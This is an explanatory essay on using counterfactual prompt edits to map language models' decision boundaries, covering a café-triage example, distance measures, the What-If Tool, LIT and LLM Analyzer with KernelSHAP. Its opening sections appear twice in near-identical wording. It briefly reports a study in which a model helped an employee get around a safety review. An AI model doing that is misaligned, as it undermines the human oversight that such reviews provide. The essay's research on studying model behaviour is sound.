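# Using what-if edits to find the decision boundaries and failures of language models

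## What a what-if question asks of a language model

A counterfactual edit is a change to a prompt or an example, made to see whether a model's output changes. The person making the edit keeps everything else the same, runs the model again and compares the answers. With a language model, this takes no special access, because anyone who can type a prompt can change a phrase in it and send it again.

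The practice is older than chatbots. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions to people with statements such as "the bank refused your loan because you earn £30,000, and would have approved it if you earned £45,000." A year later, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced a Google program that let users edit a record and see how the prediction changed, or press a button to find the most similar record with a different prediction. Some of the terms from this earlier work, which dealt with models that returned a label or a score, need more care with a language model because it returns free text that often differs the next time.

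### One message, edited a phrase at a time

In this invented example, with invented numbers, a company that sells shop equipment uses a language model to sort customer messages. The prompt includes the instruction "Begin your reply with URGENT or NOT URGENT, then give a reason." One customer writes, "The card reader in our café stopped working this morning. We have a queue at the till. Could someone call me back?" An employee sends this message to the model 20 times, then changes one thing at a time and sends each new version 20 times.

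| Version of the message | "URGENT" replies out of 20 | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 90% |
| Without "We have a queue at the till" | 16 | 80% |
| "card reader" becomes "milk frother" | 12 | 60% |
| "this morning" becomes "last month" | 7 | 35% |
| "No rush, but" goes in before "could someone call me back?" | 3 | 15% |
| Whole message becomes "Thanks, the new card reader works well" | 0 | 0% |

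Every row below the first is a counterfactual edit, and the sorting model is the target model, the one whose behaviour the employee is examining. To fill in the middle column, she needs an evaluator, a rule that turns a free-text response into yes or no. Her rule is "the reply begins with URGENT", because "the reply contains the word urgent" would have counted every NOT URGENT as a yes. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar text match, checking whether the reply to a medical question contains "Nitrofurantoin", a drug name. When matching a single word isn't enough, a second model can be the evaluator. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers one fixed yes/no question about each of ten responses, before and after the edit.

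The outcome rate is the share of repeated responses to one prompt that satisfy the evaluator. Without repetition, the employee could mistake random variation for an effect of her edit, since one in ten runs of the unedited message returns NOT URGENT. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which an edit changed the rate. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B stated the wrong range for the numbers returned by a short function called randomNum(max, min). Renaming the two parameters a and b, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, reduced the errors to 1 of 30 responses.

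A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches. If the model's answers are partly random, the boundary lies where the outcome rate crosses a chosen level, such as one half. At that level, the milk frother stays on the urgent side, but "last month" does not. A company that worries about missing emergencies might require 70%, which would move the milk frother to the non-urgent side without any change in the model.

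An edit is valid if it changes the answer as intended. Suppose the employee wanted to turn "urgent" into "not urgent", with the level at one half. "Last month", "No rush, but" and the thank-you note are valid, and the other two edits are not. The thank-you note is still close to useless, because it replaces the whole text and so gives no hint of which parts of the original affected the answer. It lacks minimality, meaning that it is much larger than the change of answer required.

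These edits have not yet revealed a mistake. Most people would agree that a fault from last month is less pressing than one from this morning. "No rush, but" is more worrying, because the card reader is still dead, the queue is still there and the customer was only being polite. If the model also labels "No rush, but there is smoke coming out of the card reader" NOT URGENT, and does the same with other polite reports of emergencies, the company has found a failure mode, a kind of input on which the model errs repeatedly for what appears to be the same reason. Recognising a failure mode requires a standard for the right answer, which reruns alone cannot supply.

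### Why "nearest" needs a distance

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The minimal counterfactual is the nearest input x′ to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x):

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a distance, a rule for how far apart two inputs are, and the definition can't be applied until someone chooses one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) make this point explicitly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* and test four distances. They could also find the true nearest input, because they used small tables containing every combination of a few features (1,920 combinations of age and education level, in one case) and asked the model about all of them. This method doesn't work for free text, because the possible inputs can't all be listed.

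How much hangs on the choice is plain from an old example with a tiny network. Wachter and colleagues trained it to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, then looked for the smallest change that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With distance in raw units, the "smallest" change cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely touched the exam. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so raw units make grades cheap to move; for another student the same method proposed a grade average of minus 1.6. They then divided each difference by how much that feature typically varies:

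d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a student's value and the median. With the same network, the first student now kept the 3.1 and needed an exam score of 34.

Closeness is harder to measure for text. Changing "this morning" to "last month" swaps two words, while "No rush, but" adds three, so the first edit is smaller by word count. The second might well be smaller by a measure based on meaning, because it leaves every fact about the breakdown alone. A nearby input may also be one that nobody would write. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited film reviews automatically and turned "rich with human events" into "vibrant with devoid events". They kept such sentences because a model will do *something* with them, which is a fair reason if the aim is to cover all possible behaviour, but less so if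 the aim is to learn about real customers. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different nearby counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one, since the closest may depend on something the person cannot change.

### Editing the example and editing the instruction

So far the customer's message has varied while the instruction stayed fixed. The employee could instead keep the message fixed and add "Judge the problem, not the customer's tone" to the prompt. If p is the instruction, the model under that instruction is a function f_p. Editing the message changes the input x and shows where the boundary of f_p lies, whereas editing the instruction replaces f_p with another function, which applies to every message the company receives and may have a different boundary.

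The purposes usually differ as well. People edit instructions to get better results, and they judge an edit by accuracy over a whole set of examples. *SAGE* (2026), a system in which AI agents rewrite prompts, is typical. It directs an agent to look for error patterns that could be fixed through the prompt to raise task accuracy. But an instruction edit can also serve diagnosis. Karvonen and colleagues used one to trace a model's willingness to help an employee get round a safety review to a line in its standing instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Still, a prompt that works better is poor evidence that its author understands the model, and mapping a decision boundary well doesn't improve results until somebody acts on the findings.

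### Four questions people ask

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM and compiled a bank of questions that users ask AI systems. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) counted 16 of the bank's 43 questions as counterfactual. At the time, only a handful of papers on language processing had tried to produce counterfactual explanations. Cheng and colleagues later reworded four kinds of question for language models.

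We might ask which parts of the café owner's message led the model to label it urgent. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The table gives a crude one, in which the queue accounts for ten percentage points. This attribution is easy to over-interpret. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

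An example of a what-if question is "What would the model answer if the message said 'last month'?" Of the questions, this one takes the least work to answer, since it needs one edit and some reruns.

Liao and colleagues call the question of how to get a different answer "how to be that", and it usually implies finding the smallest change that works. Any valid edit proves that the answer can flip, but showing that no smaller edit would have flipped it requires a search and a distance measure for comparing the sizes of edits.

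*How far can the input change before the answer does?* They call this "how to still be this", and it concerns the largest change that leaves the answer the same. No single edit can establish that limit, and even after a hundred edits leave the answer unchanged, another might change it. In the example, the message stays urgent without the queue, and it stays urgent with a milk frother, but nobody has tried both edits at once, and together they might change the answer.

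### What counts as success

If the company's staff spend an afternoon editing messages, they may find failures, such as the trouble with politely worded emergencies. A study can count these failures and check whether they recur.

They may also be better at predicting the model. Researchers test this in two ways. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts how the answer will change when someone edits the input. Both tests measure the person's mental model, a working idea of how the target model behaves. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) represents this mental model as a function h that maps each new input to either a predicted output or ⊥, for "cannot tell". A good explanation should give a person an h that covers many inputs and agrees with the model on them.

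A test of this kind has to prevent people from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. If the sorter is correct nine times in ten, a newcomer who has never seen it can predict its output nine times in ten by sorting the messages correctly herself. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict a "robot's" answer rather than give their own.

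Researchers can also measure task results, such as whether urgent messages now reach someone sooner or whether a person makes better decisions with the model's help. They can also ask users to rate how well they understand the model, which takes very little effort.

Hase and Bansal found that showing people a similar example from the model's training data raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 9.5 percentage points but did not detectably raise it in forward simulation. The margins of error were wide, nearly ten points either way on the forward test. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they then answered correctly.

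People can predict a model's outputs accurately and still be wrong about the rule it follows. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated classifier would label curves, with a stretch of each curve highlighted as important. Among those who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels. Of these 23, only 12 could name the rule, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern, though a rule about the shapes of curves is hard to put into words.

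People can also get better at predicting a model without getting better at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found in experiments with 3,800 participants that people could better simulate a simple model whose workings they could see, but were worse at noticing when it had made a large error, apparently because they had too much to look at. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people about the fat content of meals. Participants preferred and trusted explanations by example when predicting the AI's answers, but preferred explanations by general rule when making their own decisions with its advice, even though the examples were what helped them spot the AI's errors.

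None of these four studies used a language model, so their numbers may not carry over. But I think the reasons for the gaps apply to any model. Finding a failure requires knowing the right answer, predicting the model requires knowing what it will answer, and doing the task well requires knowing when to overrule the model.

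## What a what-if question asks of a language model

A counterfactual edit is a change to a prompt or an example, made to see whether a model's output changes. The person making the edit keeps everything else the same, runs the model again and compares the answers. Anyone who can send a language model a prompt can do this without special access.

The practice is older than chatbots. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that people should get explanations of automated decisions in the form "the bank refused your loan because you earn £30,000, and would have approved it if you earned £45,000." *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced a Google program that let users edit a record and see how the prediction changed, or jump to the most similar record with a different prediction. Those models returned a label or a score,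 whereas a language model returns free text that often differs from one run to the next, so some of the older terms have to be used more carefully.

### One message, edited a phrase at a time

This example and its numbers are invented. A company that sells shop equipment uses a language model to sort customer messages. The model's prompt includes the instruction "Begin your reply with URGENT or NOT URGENT, then give a reason." One customer writes, "The card reader in our café stopped working this morning. We have a queue at the till. Could someone call me back?" An employee sends this message to the model 20 times, then changes one thing at a time and sends each new version 20 times.

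| Version of the message | "URGENT" replies out of 20 | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 90% |
| Without "We have a queue at the till" | 16 | 80% |
| "card reader" becomes "milk frother" | 12 | 60% |
| "this morning" becomes "last month" | 7 | 35% |
| "No rush, but" goes in before "could someone call me back?" | 3 | 15% |
| Whole message becomes "Thanks, the new card reader works well" | 0 | 0% |

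Every row below the first is a counterfactual edit, and the sorting model is the target model, whose behaviour the employee is examining. To fill in the middle column, she needs an evaluator, a rule that turns a free-text response into yes or no. Her rule is "the reply begins with URGENT". The rule "the reply contains the word urgent" would have counted every NOT URGENT as a yes. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) also uses a plain text match, checking whether the reply to a medical question contains "Nitrofurantoin", the name of a drug. When checking for a single word isn't enough, a second model can apply the rule. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers one fixed yes/no question about each of ten responses, before and after the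 edit.

The outcome rate is the share of repeated responses to one prompt that satisfy the evaluator. One run in ten of the *unedited* message comes back NOT URGENT, so without repetition the employee could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of her edit. In a real case, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), stating the wrong range for its return values in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two parameters a and b, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the error in 1 of 30.

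A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches. If the model's answers are partly random, the boundary lies where the outcome rate crosses a chosen level, such as one half. At that level, the milk frother is on the urgent side and "last month" is on the non-urgent side. A company worried about missing emergencies might require a rate of 70%, which would move the milk frother to the non-urgent side without any change to the model.

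An edit is valid if it changes the answer as intended. Suppose the employee wanted to change "urgent" to "not urgent", with the level at one half. "Last month", "No rush, but" and the thank-you note are then valid, and the other two edits are not. But the thank-you note is nearly useless because it replaces everything, so it doesn't show what in the original mattered. It lacks minimality, meaning that it is much larger than it needs to be to change the answer.

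These edits have not yet revealed a mistake. Most people would agree that a fault from last month is less urgent than one from this morning. The effect of "No rush, but" is more worrying, because the card reader is still dead, the queue is still there and the customer was only being polite. If the model also labels "No rush, but there is smoke coming out of the card reader" as NOT URGENT, and does the same with other politely worded emergencies, the company has found a failure mode, a kind of input on which the model errs repeatedly for what appears to be the same reason. To recognise a failure mode, the company needs a standard for the right answer, which reruns alone cannot provide.

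### Why "nearest" needs a distance

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The minimal counterfactual is the nearest input x′ to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x):

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a distance, a rule for how far apart two inputs are, and the definition is incomplete until someone chooses that rule. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) make this point explicitly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* and test four distances. They could also find the true nearest input, because they asked the model about every entry in small tables that hold all combinations of a few features (in one case, 1,920 combinations of age and education level). This method doesn't work for free text, where the possible inputs can't all be listed.

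An old example with a tiny network shows how much hangs on the choice. Wachter and colleagues trained it to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, then looked for the smallest change that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With distance in raw units, the "smallest" change cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely touched the exam. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so raw units make grades cheap to move; for another student the same method proposed a grade average of minus 1.6. They then divided each difference by how much that feature typically varies:

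d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a student's value and the median. With the same network, the first student now kept the 3.1 and needed an exam score of 34.

This problem is worse with text. Changing "this morning" to "last month" swaps two words, while "No rush, but" adds three, so the first edit is smaller by word count. The second might well be smaller by a distance based on meaning, because it leaves every fact about the breakdown unchanged. A nearby input may also be one that nobody would write. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited film reviews automatically and turned "rich with human events" into "vibrant with devoid events". They kept such sentences because a model will still respond to them in some way, which is a fair reason if the aim is to cover all possible behaviour but less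 so if the aim is to learn about real customers. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different nearby counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one, since the closest may depend on something the person cannot change.

### Editing the example and editing the instruction

So far only the customer's message has varied, but the employee could instead keep the message fixed and add a line to the instruction, such as "Judge the problem, not the customer's tone." With instruction p, the model is a function f_p. Editing the message changes the input x and shows where the boundary of f_p lies. A change to the instruction replaces f_p with a different function for every message the company receives, and the new function's boundary may lie elsewhere.

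The purposes usually differ as well. People edit instructions to get better results, and they judge an edit by accuracy over a whole set of examples. *SAGE* (2026) describes a typical system, in which AI agents help improve prompts and one agent is told to look for error patterns that could be fixed in the prompt to raise task accuracy. But editing an instruction can also help diagnose a model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that helped an employee get around a safety review, and they traced this to a line in its standing instructions that called for it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Still, a prompt that works better is poor evidence that its author understands the model, and mapping a decision boundary doesn't improve results until someone acts on the findings.

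### Four questions people ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM and built a bank of questions that users ask AI systems. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) counted 16 of the bank's 43 questions as counterfactual. At the time, only a handful of papers had tried to produce counterfactual explanations. Cheng and colleagues later reworded four kinds of question for language models.

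*Why, or why not?* Which parts of the café owner's message led the model to classify it as urgent? The usual answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The table gives a crude one, in which the queue contributes ten percentage points. It is easy to read too much into this score. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature may still be relevant even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

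An example of a what-if question is "What would the model answer if the message said 'last month'?" Of the questions, this kind takes the least work to answer, because one edit and some reruns are enough.

The question of how to get a different answer, which Liao and colleagues call "how to be that", usually implies finding the smallest change that works. Any valid edit that flips the answer proves that it can flip, but showing that no smaller edit would have done so requires a search and a way to measure the distance between inputs.

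*How far can the input change before the answer does?* They call this "how to still be this", meaning the largest change that leaves the answer the same. No single edit can establish it, and even after a hundred edits that don't change the answer, another one could. In the example, the message stays urgent without the queue, and it stays urgent with a milk frother, but nobody has tried both edits at once, and together they might change the answer.

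### What counts as success

If the company's staff spend an afternoon editing messages, they may find failures, such as the trouble with politely worded emergencies. A study can count these failures and check that they recur.

They may also be better at predicting the model. Researchers test this in two ways. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's answer to it, then predicts how the answer will change when someone edits the input. Both test the person's mental model, which is their idea of how the language model behaves. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) writes this mental model as a function h that assigns to each new input either a predicted output or the symbol ⊥, for "cannot tell". A good explanation should give a person an h that predicts outputs for inputs other than the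 original, and those predictions should match what the model actually outputs.

A test of this kind must keep people from scoring well just by answering correctly themselves. If the sorter is correct nine times in ten, someone who has never seen it can predict it nine times in ten by judging the messages correctly. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" rather than give their own.

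Task results show whether urgent messages now reach someone sooner, or whether a person makes better decisions with the model's help. Users can also rate how well they understand the model, and these ratings are very easy to collect.

These measures do not necessarily rise and fall together. Hase and Bansal found that showing people a similar stored example raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 9.5 percentage points, with no detectable gain in forward simulation. The margins of error were wide, nearly ten points either way on the forward test. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they then answered correctly.

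People can predict a model's outputs accurately and still be wrong about the rule it follows. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated classifier would label curves, with a stretch of each curve highlighted as important. Among those who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly. Only 12 of the 23 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern, though a rule about the shapes of curves is hard to put into words.

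People who can predict a model better may also be no better at catching its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people could better simulate a simple model when they could see its workings, but were worse at noticing when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much to look at. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people about the fat content of meals. Participants preferred and trusted explanations based on examples when they had to predict the AI's answer, but preferred explanations based on general rules when they used its advice to make their own decisions, even though it was the examples that helped them spot the AI's errors.

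None of these four studies used a language model, so their numbers may not carry over, but the reasons for the gaps probably do. Finding a failure requires knowing the right answer, whereas predicting requires knowing the model's answer, right or wrong. Doing the task well requires some of both, as well as knowing when to overrule the model. With language models, the score also depends on who makes the edits and how. When Hong and Roth edited questions by adding background facts, the stronger of their two AI judges already predicted 63% of the model's answers without any explanation, which left little for an explanation to improve.

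People who work on what-if editing disagree about who should choose the edits and whether the effort is worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues want users to make and inspect the edits themselves, because they see explanation as a back-and-forth in which one answer raises the next question. *TACRED Revisited* (2020), following a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2019, has the analyst state a suspicion as a rule, gather every example that fits it, whether the model got it right or wrong, and only then rewrite them. Karvonen and colleagues give the search to an AI agent, which runs 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour it investigates. The sceptics' case rests on results like those in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), where Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave some of their 64 participants control over how a program generated counterfactuals. Having control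 changed how participants explored and tired them more, but did not improve their objective understanding.

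## The case for letting people explore by editing

Cheng and colleagues want users to make the edits because they think a finished explanation, such as a highlighted phrase or a written justification, answers only one question, which its designer chose in advance. A user who finds the answer odd has follow-up questions, such as whether the result would be the same without this phrase or for a different customer. On this view, people come to understand a model by guessing how it works, editing an input to test the guess, and guessing again when the output surprises them. Liao and colleagues similarly argue that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the user's question.

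Much of the theory comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017) reviewed this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, covering more than 250 publications. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of a particular alternative, and they expect one or two relevant causes. Miller describes an experiment in which participants explained why a man named George had assaulted someone after a school fight. They picked different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, and irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme.

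An explanation generated once for everybody can't be tailored to what a particular reader knows or needs. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) therefore suggests always treating the explanation of machine-learning models as an interactive process, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls interactivity essential.

This argument has a gap, though. In the studies that Miller reviews, the explainers were people, who can see that a listener is confused and try something else. A language model just answers the edited prompt, so the user also has to do the explainer's job of picking the comparison, noticing what is missing and working out what the result means. Miller does allow for questions asked through actions on a visual object and answered in pictures, but only experiments with actual tools can show whether people do the explainer's job well.

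### Google's What-If Tool

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018 for models that sort records into classes or predict a number. The user loads a trained model and some data, and the tool works only from the model's inputs and outputs. Wexler and his co-authors described it in detail in 2019, using an example in which a single edit would have misled the user.

In the example, a neural network and a simple linear model predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They give different predictions for a person with a capital gain of $3,411. The network gives this person a score of 0.336 for high income, below the cut-off of 0.5. When the user changes the capital gain to $20,000 and reruns the network, the score rises to 0.991. This suggests that the network gives higher scores to people with larger capital gains.

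Next the user asks for the most similar person in the data whom the network does place in the high-income group. This person is slightly younger, works longer hours and, puzzlingly, has a capital gain of zero. To investigate, the user can have the tool plot the network's score across the full range of capital gains. The plot shows that small gains lower the score and large gains raise it, but a gain of zero does not count against the person. About 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, which helps explain why the network learned to treat zero as a special case.

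To find the most similar record, the tool adds up the differences between two people over all their features. It divides each numerical difference by that feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For a category such as occupation, a match counts as zero and a mismatch counts as the probability that two people in the data share a value. A mismatch therefore counts for more when most people are alike on that feature. Because the result is always a real record, the tool can't propose an absurd value such as a grade average of minus 1.6. But a real neighbour usually differs in several ways at once, as this one did in age, hours and capital gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause as a hand edit does.

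Users can also split the data into groups, such as by sex and race, and compare the model's accuracy and types of error across them. In the census example, both models were more accurate for women and predicted high income for a much larger share of men. The tool can then set a separate cut-off for each group. It raised the men's cut-off and lowered the women's to equalise the shares predicted to have high income.

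Reports of real use are mostly about finding faults. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records, edited some values by hand and plotted the effect of one feature across its range. The line was flat for every record the researcher checked. The feature should have mattered a lot, so the researcher searched the code and found a bug that kept it from reaching the live model. An engineer at a similar company compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement. One version nearly always gave higher predictions, and the engineer traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

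In the third report, MIT students trained a simple model on records of stops by the Boston police to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. They expected age, gender and race to matter, and found that all three did. But for many stops, the nearest record with the opposite prediction was identical except for the date, the time and the officer's ID number. The students had not planned to look into the officer's role, but they concluded that the officer was the most important input.

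The two bugs were real, and one had gone unnoticed for some time, so these reports are decent evidence that exploration can uncover failures. They are weaker evidence for editing, since the engineer found the swapped measurements by plotting data and comparing two models. Wexler and colleagues report no comparison with people who used another tool, no count of sessions that turned up nothing, and no test of whether users could predict the model's outputs on new records. The students' conclusion is about a model that imitates the police, so it applies to the police only as far as the imitation is accurate.

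During the tool's 15 months of development, the team learned that interaction can also make a tool harder to use. In an early version, moving a cut-off immediately rearranged the data points on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing, even though designers usually consider such tight linking good practice. The team replaced the moving points with a steadier display of error tables and curves.

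Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) brought the same approach to models that process text in *The Language Interpretability Tool*. They tested a BERT model, an early kind of language model, that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled all 56 test sentences containing "not". To check whether it handled negation well, they edited the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", in which a feature attribution had marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original made it mildly positive. Both results agree with the attribution, and the user can see the effect of each edit directly instead of trusting a coloured highlight. As with the What-If Tool, the evidence consists of worked examples.

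Many more such tools followed, and *PRAXA* (2025) drew on 141 publications to work out a common grammar for what-if analysis.

### How LLM Analyzer generates its edits

A person editing a long prompt by hand will only get through a few versions, and a program that deletes words at random will produce mostly nonsense. *Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) introduced LLM Analyzer to deal with both problems. The system generates a large batch of readable edits, runs them all through the language model and lets the user search the results.

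The system first runs a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck," the adjective "intense" can be removed without harm, but "reports" needs its subject, and "in" makes no sense without "neck". The system marks each dependency as removable or unremovable and joins every unremovable word to the word it depends on. This leaves a few larger segments such as "The patient reports", "pain" and "in the neck". Either of two words joined by "and" can be removed, but not both, so the system adds a placeholder above the pair.

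Three rules then determine which combinations of segments make an acceptable sentence:

- If a segment goes, everything that depends on it goes too. Without "pain", there can be no "in the neck".
- If a segment stays, the parts it can't do without stay too. A version that keeps "reports" also keeps "the patient".
- If the placeholder for "and" stays, at least one of the joined parts stays, so the patient still has something to report.

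The effect is easiest to see in one of the paper's sample sentences, about a pregnant woman of 23 who feels burning when she urinates. Its core is "A woman presents", and five other parts can be removed: the age, "pregnant", "at 22 weeks gestation", "with burning" and "upon urination". If each part could be removed independently, there would be 32 versions. The first rule excludes the eight that keep "upon urination" without "with burning", which leaves 24, from the core alone to the full sentence. Freely deleting any of the full sentence's 13 words would allow 8,192 combinations.

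To test the method, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from each of five collections, covering medicine, law, finance, education and news. The system generated about 46 variants of each sentence in 0.7 seconds on a laptop. An automatic grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the variants, ranging from 95.9% for finance to 98.3% for medicine. They had planned to compare the system with Polyjuice, an earlier program that generates edits with a small language model, but Polyjuice would have needed over an hour per sentence to produce a similar number of variants.

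A grammar checker is a weak test of whether a sentence makes sense. The printed samples include "You're losing money in than one way" and "Requires States to allocate funds according", and even a grammatical remnant such as "We are" is not much use. The test also covered only removals, although the system also lets users make replacements, such as swapping "in the neck" for "in the stomach". In 2024 users had to type the alternatives themselves. The revised system uses a language model to generate two lists of suggestions, one that preserves the meaning and one that changes it substantially.

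The user can also set how finely the system cuts the text. Merging "intense", "pain" and "in the neck" into one segment reduces the number of variants, and the user can split the segment again if it turns out to matter. Parts of the prompt that the system should not change, such as the question and its answer options, go into a template.

### From responses to scores

Before running anything, the user defines an evaluator. If a text match is too crude, the user can write a statement and have a language model judge whether the response implies or contradicts it. The system then collects five responses to each variant, so the outcome rate can take only six values and is a noisy estimate.

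The revised system scores the segments with KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the segments are the team and the outcome rate is the winnings. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome rate when that segment is added, taken over every order in which the message could be built up from nothing. In the café example, deleting the queue from an otherwise complete message changed the outcome rate by ten percentage points. The queue's Shapley value would also reflect how much it matters when the message doesn't mention a card reader, or doesn't say that the fault began this morning.

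Trying every order would take far too many runs. KernelSHAP instead fits a simple sum to the variants that the system has run:

f(z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

M is the number of segments, and zᵢ is 1 if a variant keeps segment i and 0 if it doesn't. f(z) is the variant's outcome rate, φ₀ is a baseline and φᵢ is the score for segment i. The method chooses the scores that bring the sum as close as possible to the observed rates, but it counts some variants much more heavily than others. A variant that keeps |z| of the M segments has the weight

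w(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|)]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| segments out of M. With 14 segments, a variant that keeps only one of them, or all but one, counts 924 times as much as a variant that keeps seven. The extremes weigh so much because they come closest to showing what one segment does alone, or what its absence does when everything else is in place.

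A sum of separate scores can't represent segments whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a model treats two symptoms as an emergency only when the patient has both. KernelSHAP would give each symptom part of the credit, but the scores wouldn't show that neither symptom is enough alone. Cheng and colleagues use a case like this to argue that users need the individual examples as well as the scores.

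The system therefore uses a single table with a row for each variant, a column for each segment and a coloured cell where the variant keeps that segment. Column headings are red for segments that raise the outcome rate and blue for segments that lower it. The user can select two segments and group the variants by whether they keep both, only the first, only the second or neither. The table then shows the spread of outcome rates in each group, where a user would see that the two symptoms matter only together. One of six experts interviewed said that attributions "are not sufficient for users to make decisions" and that concrete examples help.

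### A urinary infection, edited

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an invented trainee doctor called Emma and responses from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Emma gives the model a multiple-choice exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary tract infection. The model correctly picks the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, and Emma wants to know whether it relied on the right information. Her evaluator checks whether the response contains the drug's name.

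The system divides the patient's description into 26 segments. Emma merges minor ones, such as "otherwise" in a remark that the woman feels well, and ends up with 14. The scores look sensible at first. "Burning upon urination" is among the three segments that raise the outcome rate most, and "pregnant" and "at 22 weeks gestation" also raise it.

As a doctor, she thinks the burning and the stage of pregnancy are enough to determine the answer, so she groups the variants by those two segments. Where both are present, the model usually picks nitrofurantoin, but 20 variants have an outcome rate below one half, meaning at most two of the five responses named the drug. In the 2024 version of the example, Emma reads these exceptions and finds that most lack part of the phrase "despite drinking more water and taking cranberry extract". She concludes that the model treats this phrase as crucial, though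 it should be a minor detail.

Her conclusion goes slightly beyond her evidence. The system removes that phrase from many variants, perhaps including many that the model answered correctly. To know whether the phrase's absence causes the errors, she would have to compare the error rates with and without it, which she could do by grouping the table's rows again.

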